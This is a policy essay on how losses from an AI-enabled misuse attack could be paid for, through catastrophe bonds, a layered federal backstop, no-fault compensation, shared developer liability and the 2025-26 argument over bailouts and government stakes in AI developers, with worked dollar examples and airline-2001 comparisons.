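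Some supporters think the price of such bonds would show how dangerous investors believe AI is. Trout and colleagues doubt this, because developers know far more about their models than investors do, and someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. The bonds also provide only about 0.5 percent of insurance cover against hacking, partly because investors must put up all the money in advance.

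### A federal backstop, prepared in stages

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses before one is needed. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers refuse to cover. Congress would then write a law under which insurers would pay first, AI companies together would pay next, and the government would pay last.

The law would have to define an AI catastrophe precisely and name an official to certify one. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which spent years in court over whether an insurance exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the case settled in January 2024. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also predicts disputes over which events count as an "AI incident".

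CSIS suggests covering a defined category of "foundation model failure", but this could easily exclude a misuse attack, because a model that does what a terrorist asks has arguably worked as designed. If the Treasury certified the attack as terrorism, the existing terrorism insurance programme might apply instead, but it would not pay a developer's victims if the developer was uninsured.

The strongest reason for a backstop is that insurers withdrew terrorism cover after September 2001 and construction projects stopped. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which only $56 billion was for lost lives and damaged property. They fear that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew again. Liability rules would do little about these wider losses, because people generally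 cannot sue for trade they lose when frightened customers stay at home.

CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if it were never used. The government would spend no money in that case, but it would still be taking a risk that someone else would otherwise have to pay for, as it did when it guaranteed the airlines' loans. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that the terrorism programme has created moral hazard.

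CSIS takes its three layers from the Price-Anderson Act and describes the government as paying once the nuclear industry's money runs out. But for commercial reactors, the Act only leaves Congress to decide who pays above the cap. An AI law copied from it could therefore leave victims waiting for Congress to act, as the victims of 11 September did. CSIS also warns that the nuclear model fits AI poorly, because a reactor accident happens in one place, while one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. A single biological attack would be closer to the nuclear case.

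CSIS also wants governments to license private organisations to check AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored its paper. Under an Ohio bill, developers that passed the check would be presumed not liable. Victims could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, misled the checkers or hidden a risk. In the earlier example of an attack on Chicago, victims would probably recover nothing if an engineer had switched off the filter by accident. The bill was still in committee in August 2026. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks chose the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the checkers would need a public licence and could not own shares in the companies they checked, but those companies would still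 pay their fees.

### No-fault compensation

All the liability proposals require victims to connect their losses to a particular developer, but a public no-fault scheme could pay them without that connection. Ramakrishnan cites a 2019 proposal by Jin Yoshikawa for no-fault social insurance that would replace most lawsuits over the AI injuries it covered.

Ramakrishnan sees a case for public compensation, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but asks why only people injured by AI should receive it. Someone poisoned by a terrorist has the same injuries whether the terrorist used a library book or a chatbot. Victims of earlier bombings made the same complaint about the Victim Compensation Fund created in 2001.

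If a tax-funded scheme took away the right to sue, it would also leave developers with little reason to be careful. Congress could reduce this problem by charging developers a levy based on the risk they pose, or by letting the government take over victims' claims to recover its payments from a negligent developer (subrogation).

### One $40 billion loss under three proposals

Suppose attackers use an AI model to cause $40 billion of harm. Its developer has $500 million of liability insurance and can pay another $10 billion before it runs out of money. The four other frontier developers can all pay what they owe, and there are no legal costs.

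Under strict liability alone, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill, victims collect the insurance and the developer's $10 billion. Adding Friedman's plan to strict liability would make the four other developers pay the remaining $29.5 billion, or about $7.4 billion each if the formula rates them equally risky.

The layered backstop example assumes that insurers pay the first $500 million, the five developers split the next $15 billion equally, and Congress has promised to pay the rest. It also assumes that Congress has capped the developer's liability, as it has for nuclear operators.

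| Who pays | Strict liability alone | Shared liability | Layered backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $10 billion | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| Other developers | $0 | $29.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Taxpayers | $0 | $0 | $24.5 billion |
| Victims, unpaid | $29.5 billion | $0 | $0 |

Under strict liability alone, victims recover about 26 cents per dollar lost, close to what most property claimants accepted after 11 September, and the developer goes bankrupt. The layered backstop pays victims in full and keeps the developer in business, but it costs taxpayers more than three times what the Victim Compensation Fund paid in its first 33 months.

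These results depend on the developer's wealth. A developer that could pay $40 billion would cover the whole loss under either of the first two plans, and the backstop would save it $37 billion. The shared plan also depends on competitors staying solvent. If two of the four could not pay, victims would lose about $15 billion unless the other two had to cover it.

### What Congress could still do after an attack

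Most proposals to make AI companies pay would have to become law before the attack. A new strict liability rule could cover later attacks, but applying it to one that had already happened would invite a constitutional challenge, as would making competitors pay for it. Insurers will not sell coverage for a loss that has already occurred, and investors will not buy a bond against one. Insurance against another attack might also be hard to find, as it was after September 2001.

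Congress can act at short notice to spend public money on victims, limit what a company owes for a past attack, and promise to bear part of the losses from future ones. It did all three in the Stabilization Act, through the Fund, the liability cap and the temporary cover for later attacks on airlines. The no-fault and backstop proposals resemble those measures most closely. In 2001 Congress did not make Delta or Southwest pay for the hijackings of other airlines' planes, and the liability cap ruled out punitive damages.

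Congress could also get less from developers in return for its support once an attack had happened and it feared that they would collapse. Trout and colleagues argue that a government that commits to support in advance can demand security measures, openness and contributions to the cost in exchange. Congress granted the airlines up to $5 billion in cash within a week of their request, with almost no conditions.

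## The argument over a financial rescue of AI companies

The airlines asked Congress for money after the September 2001 attacks had driven away passengers, but Americans began arguing about a rescue of AI companies in November 2025, while investors were still putting large sums into them. Most of the argument has been about a market collapse, in which investors stop covering the companies' losses. An attack that misused a developer's AI model could also ruin the developer, through victims' claims or a government order to stop selling its models, but this has received much less attention.

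### OpenAI's backstop remark

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, started the dispute at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025. She suggested that the federal government provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance chips for data centres, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). She said this would make borrowing cheaper and let companies borrow more against the same assets, as quoted in The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026).

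Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. Banks might lend $6 billion at 9 percent interest without a government guarantee, or $8 billion at 6 percent with one. The guarantee would reduce the money the owners had to put in themselves from $4 billion to $2 billion, and their yearly interest from $540 million to $480 million. If the project failed, taxpayers could owe the banks up to $8 billion.

Friar retreated that evening, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote: "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers." He added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions or lose in the market (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for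 AI* (2025)). A day later, administration officials said a backstop was not on the table (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

OpenAI had asked for other kinds of help. In March 2025 it urged the White House to provide tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure, and in October it asked for a semiconductor tax credit to cover more of the AI supply chain. A tax credit for a healthy company is not a bailout, but these requests explain why Altman's denial did not satisfy Senator Elizabeth Warren, who demanded assurances that the government would not rescue OpenAI or its competitors.

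David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, revived the suspicion on 24 November. He wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth, and added, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." He later said he was puzzled that anyone took this as support for a bailout.

### Shares for the government

Altman had also been discussing a different arrangement, in which the government could hold shares in AI companies. He first suggested it to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth of AI. Trump confirmed his interest in June, saying a public partnership with the companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

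In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) reports that the government would pay nothing for the shares. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking 50 percent of the voting shares of US AI companies for a public fund.

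The offer fitted Trump's wider policy. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), his administration had already taken stakes in at least ten companies, including the chipmaker Intel, often in return for federal money that Congress had meant to give without taking shares.

In 2001 the Stabilization Board took warrants in return for the risk it accepted. OpenAI was offering shares before any rescue, and the reports mention no promise of help in return. Critics still worried that ownership would make a bailout more tempting. A 5 percent stake would create only a modest financial incentive. If a $50 billion rescue restored $500 billion of a company's value, the government's shares would gain $25 billion, half of what it had spent. With the 50 percent stake Sanders proposed, they would gain $250 billion. His plan was meant to give the public control, but it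 would also give the government a much stronger financial reason to save the companies.

A stake could also affect safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The government might also favour OpenAI over Anthropic, which was not discussing a stake and was in open conflict with the administration.

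### The case against a rescue

The most detailed argument against a rescue is *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, which Matthew Scherer wrote in spring 2026 for the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. Scherer rejects two claims he expects AI companies to make after a crash: that the country needs them, and that they deserve help because they are basically sound or could not have foreseen their troubles.

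Scherer argues that AI companies employ too few people for their failure to resemble a carmaker's. Nvidia and Alphabet together had about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors had in 2008, and OpenAI had about 4,000. AI companies also don't hold the money that households use to pay their bills, so a court could reorganise one without freezing payments across the economy. Scherer also argues that the companies created the danger themselves through exaggerated promises and heavy spending.

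Later events have weakened some of his evidence. He doubted that businesses could find enough profitable uses for generative AI, but Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). His airline evidence is also weak. He says billions of dollars of the 2001 aid went to companies with little connection to commercial aviation, but the major carriers got nearly nine-tenths of the cash. He also calls the rescue largely a failure because several big airlines later went bankrupt, but he overlooks the cash crisis that the grants probably prevented.

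The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, makes a more political argument. Two of its staff wrote in The American Prospect that the 2008 bank rescue hurt the Democrats and that the industries the party saved then funded its opponents' campaigns. In November 2026 the group asked Democrats to reject public money for the AI industry "under any circumstance" (Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026)). Taken literally, that would rule out help even after an attack that the developer had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

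Some of these critics think a rescue has already begun. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, describe a "covert bailout" of looser rules and protection from competition, including a bill the Senate passed in November to speed up energy projects. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* also lists tax credits, government purchases of AI and a $1 billion federal loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. Most of these policies would help the industry in good times too, so calling them all bailouts blurs the difference between subsidising a business and saving one from failure.

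Some conservatives object to the risk to taxpayers, and others to government ownership. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, complained that taxpayers would bear the losses while private firms kept the profits. Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). But Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, agreed with Sanders that the government should take half of the companies' shares.

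Polls on related questions suggest that a rescue would be unpopular. NOTUS cited a Quinnipiac survey in which 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Pew found that opposition to the 2008 bank bailouts exceeded support by 33 percentage points, even when the question described the money as a loan. Neither poll covered a rescue after a terrorist attack, when the government might present an AI company as one of the victims.

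### The case for support

Supporters of public help usually avoid the word "bailout". The basic economic argument, found in Sacks's remark about recession, is that AI spending is now so large that a sudden stop would hurt people with no connection to the industry. The companies that build data centres and supply computing power to OpenAI had borrowed about $96 billion by late 2025, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in Fortune (2025). If OpenAI stopped paying them, their lenders could lose money too.

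Scherer accepts that a crash could cause a recession and might hurt insurers, pension funds and electricity companies. He would have the government help workers, pensioners and customers directly. This is better than a bailout if officials can identify quickly enough who needs help. Supporters of an early rescue would reply that saving one large company is cheaper than dealing with the failures its collapse would cause.

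The security argument is that the United States must stay ahead of China and that its armed forces increasingly rely on commercial AI. In June 2026 the White House ordered national security agencies to speed up their use of advanced commercial models (Asianet Newsable). In the war with Iran, the military used a targeting system that included Anthropic's Claude. Scherer argues that such models make too many mistakes for life-and-death decisions, and that the government could fund military research directly.

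*Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, defends public stakes in such companies as investments in national capability rather than bailouts. But administration officials present the stakes partly as a way to help businesses "in dire straits", according to Fortune (2026). Security is also a stronger reason to keep advanced AI available than to save any particular company that makes it.

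### How an attack would differ from a crash

Scherer comes closest to discussing an attack when he considers a "lucky recession", in which a crisis elsewhere brings down AI companies and lets them claim to be innocent victims. He calls the 2001 attacks a textbook case of an outside shock. A misuse attack would also come from outside, but the attackers would have used the developer's product in a way that AI companies had warned about for years, so the developer's claim to innocence would depend on its safeguards.

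| | Market collapse | Misuse attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets into trouble first | Many AI companies and their lenders | Probably one developer |
| Why | Investors stop covering losses | Damages, lost customers or a forced shutdown |
| What would help the company | Loans, guarantees or share purchases | A liability cap, or permission to sell its models again |

The 2001 attacks hit airlines that were already losing money. Similarly, an attack that came while investors were nervous about AI could set off a general collapse.

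On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, presenting this as an update to ageing rules. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, who oppose the change, say it would protect developers from claims over incidents like the Hugging Face attack. An appeal to agencies does not itself reduce what a court can award, but it is closer to what Congress gave the airlines than anything in the dispute over data-centre loans. It is also hard to reconcile with the Treasury Secretary's statement in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build.

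### Whether a developer could still borrow

Congress has not created an equivalent of the Stabilization Board for AI, but the board's three tests are useful for considering whether to rescue a frontier developer after an attack. The company must be unable to get credit elsewhere, the borrowing must be prudent, and the wider system must need the company.

The two largest specialist developers would start from very different positions:

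| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Commitments to buy computing power | $895 billion | $750 billion through 2030 |
| Recent fundraising | $81 billion from its stock market listing | Difficulty completing a $20 billion round |

The figure for OpenAI's revenue comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and the figure for its commitments comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). The figures for OpenAI's loss and both companies' fundraising come from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

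Anthropic could probably survive a large claim if it could keep selling its models. A forced shutdown would be more dangerous. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.6 billion, so if all its revenue stopped and its costs stayed the same, the money from its listing would last:

$81 billion ÷ $17.6 billion = 4.6 quarters, or about 14 months

If it also had to pay $40 billion in damages, the money would last about seven months. OpenAI's costs were about $23.5 billion, so a completed $20 billion round would last less than three months. These figures are rough because both companies have other cash, and some of their costs, such as paying staff in shares, don't use cash.

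A much milder version of this happened in June 2026, when the government's order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks. The company still made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter. A longer ban on all its models would be different, because lenders would not know when sales would resume or how much the victims would win. A developer in that position could well pass the first test, as airlines did when lenders feared unlimited lawsuits.

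### Whether the borrowing would be prudent

OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026, according to *OpenAI*, a profile on a share-trading platform (Smalera, 2026), but much of the borrowing for its data centres is on its suppliers' books. One OpenAI executive described the strategy as using "other people's balance sheets" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions*, 2025). OpenAI's computing commitments equal about 15 years of revenue at its November rate of $50 billion a year, though it expects to grow and the payments are spread over several years.

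A guaranteed loan could therefore go straight to suppliers. The Stabilization Board made America West win concessions from its business partners before it would help, and a similar board could demand that cloud companies let a developer pay less or pay later. Those concessions might be hard to get. IFR, a financial news service, reported in early 2026 that some suppliers were already under pressure from investors over their dependence on OpenAI, and that bondholders were suing one of them, Oracle.

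AI companies also have poor collateral. An airline can pledge aircraft that other airlines will buy. AI chips last less than ten years, by Scherer's account, and lose value whenever a better one appears. A developer's most valuable property may be its models, but after an attack involving one of them, the government could make that model impossible to sell.

Officials would thus have unusual power over whether their own loan was prudent. The company might repay the money if they let it resume sales, but it probably could not if they kept the ban.

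### Whether rivals could replace it

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm. PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers that each paid Anthropic over $1 million a year. These figures show that the services matter, but the third test is whether the system could manage without a particular company.

Most users of a chatbot could switch to a competitor's within minutes. Businesses would need longer to test a new model and rebuild software around it. Finding enough computing capacity would be harder. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which suggests that even a rich developer had trouble getting enough through its regular contracts. Rivals could probably serve the failed company's customers only by taking over some of its computers. Cloud companies own many of those machines and could rent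 them to someone else once the contracts ended.

On this evidence, a single developer would probably fail the third test, as United did in 2004. That could change if the government restricted every frontier model at once. If competitors' models had the same weakness, as Anthropic said they did in June, no rival could safely provide a substitute, and the government would face an industry-wide shutdown like that of the airlines in September 2001. Armed forces that had built a system around one company's model might also need that company to stay in business for a while, but a contract to maintain the system would cost much less than a general rescue.

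### What would survive bankruptcy

Opponents of a rescue point out that a company does not disappear when it goes bankrupt. The American Prospect notes that the data centres and intellectual property would still exist after the shareholders had lost their money. Another company could run the models, and researchers could find new jobs. But delay would do more damage to an AI company than to an airline, because the chips would be ageing and the staff could leave at any time.

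Scherer would let failing developers go bankrupt but stop the technology giants from buying them cheaply. Those giants are the buyers most able to run the models, so his rule might protect competition but interrupt the service. After a misuse attack, the government would also have to make sure that any buyer could keep the models secure.

Bankruptcy would do less for the victims. Suppose a developer has $30 billion left and owes $40 billion to victims of an attack. If they were the only creditors, they would recover 75 cents per dollar. But if the developer also broke its computing contracts and owed suppliers $110 billion, and all the claims ranked equally, everyone would recover:

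$30 billion ÷ ($40 billion + $110 billion) = 20 cents per dollar

The victims would get $8 billion. The enormous contracts that make AI companies look too important to fail would then leave less money for the victims of an attack.

In 2009 the government took a middle course with General Motors and Chrysler, lending them money while they went through bankruptcy, which both completed in weeks. It could do the same for an AI developer, keeping the models running while shareholders took the loss and suppliers accepted lower payments. Congress would have to decide separately how much to pay the victims.
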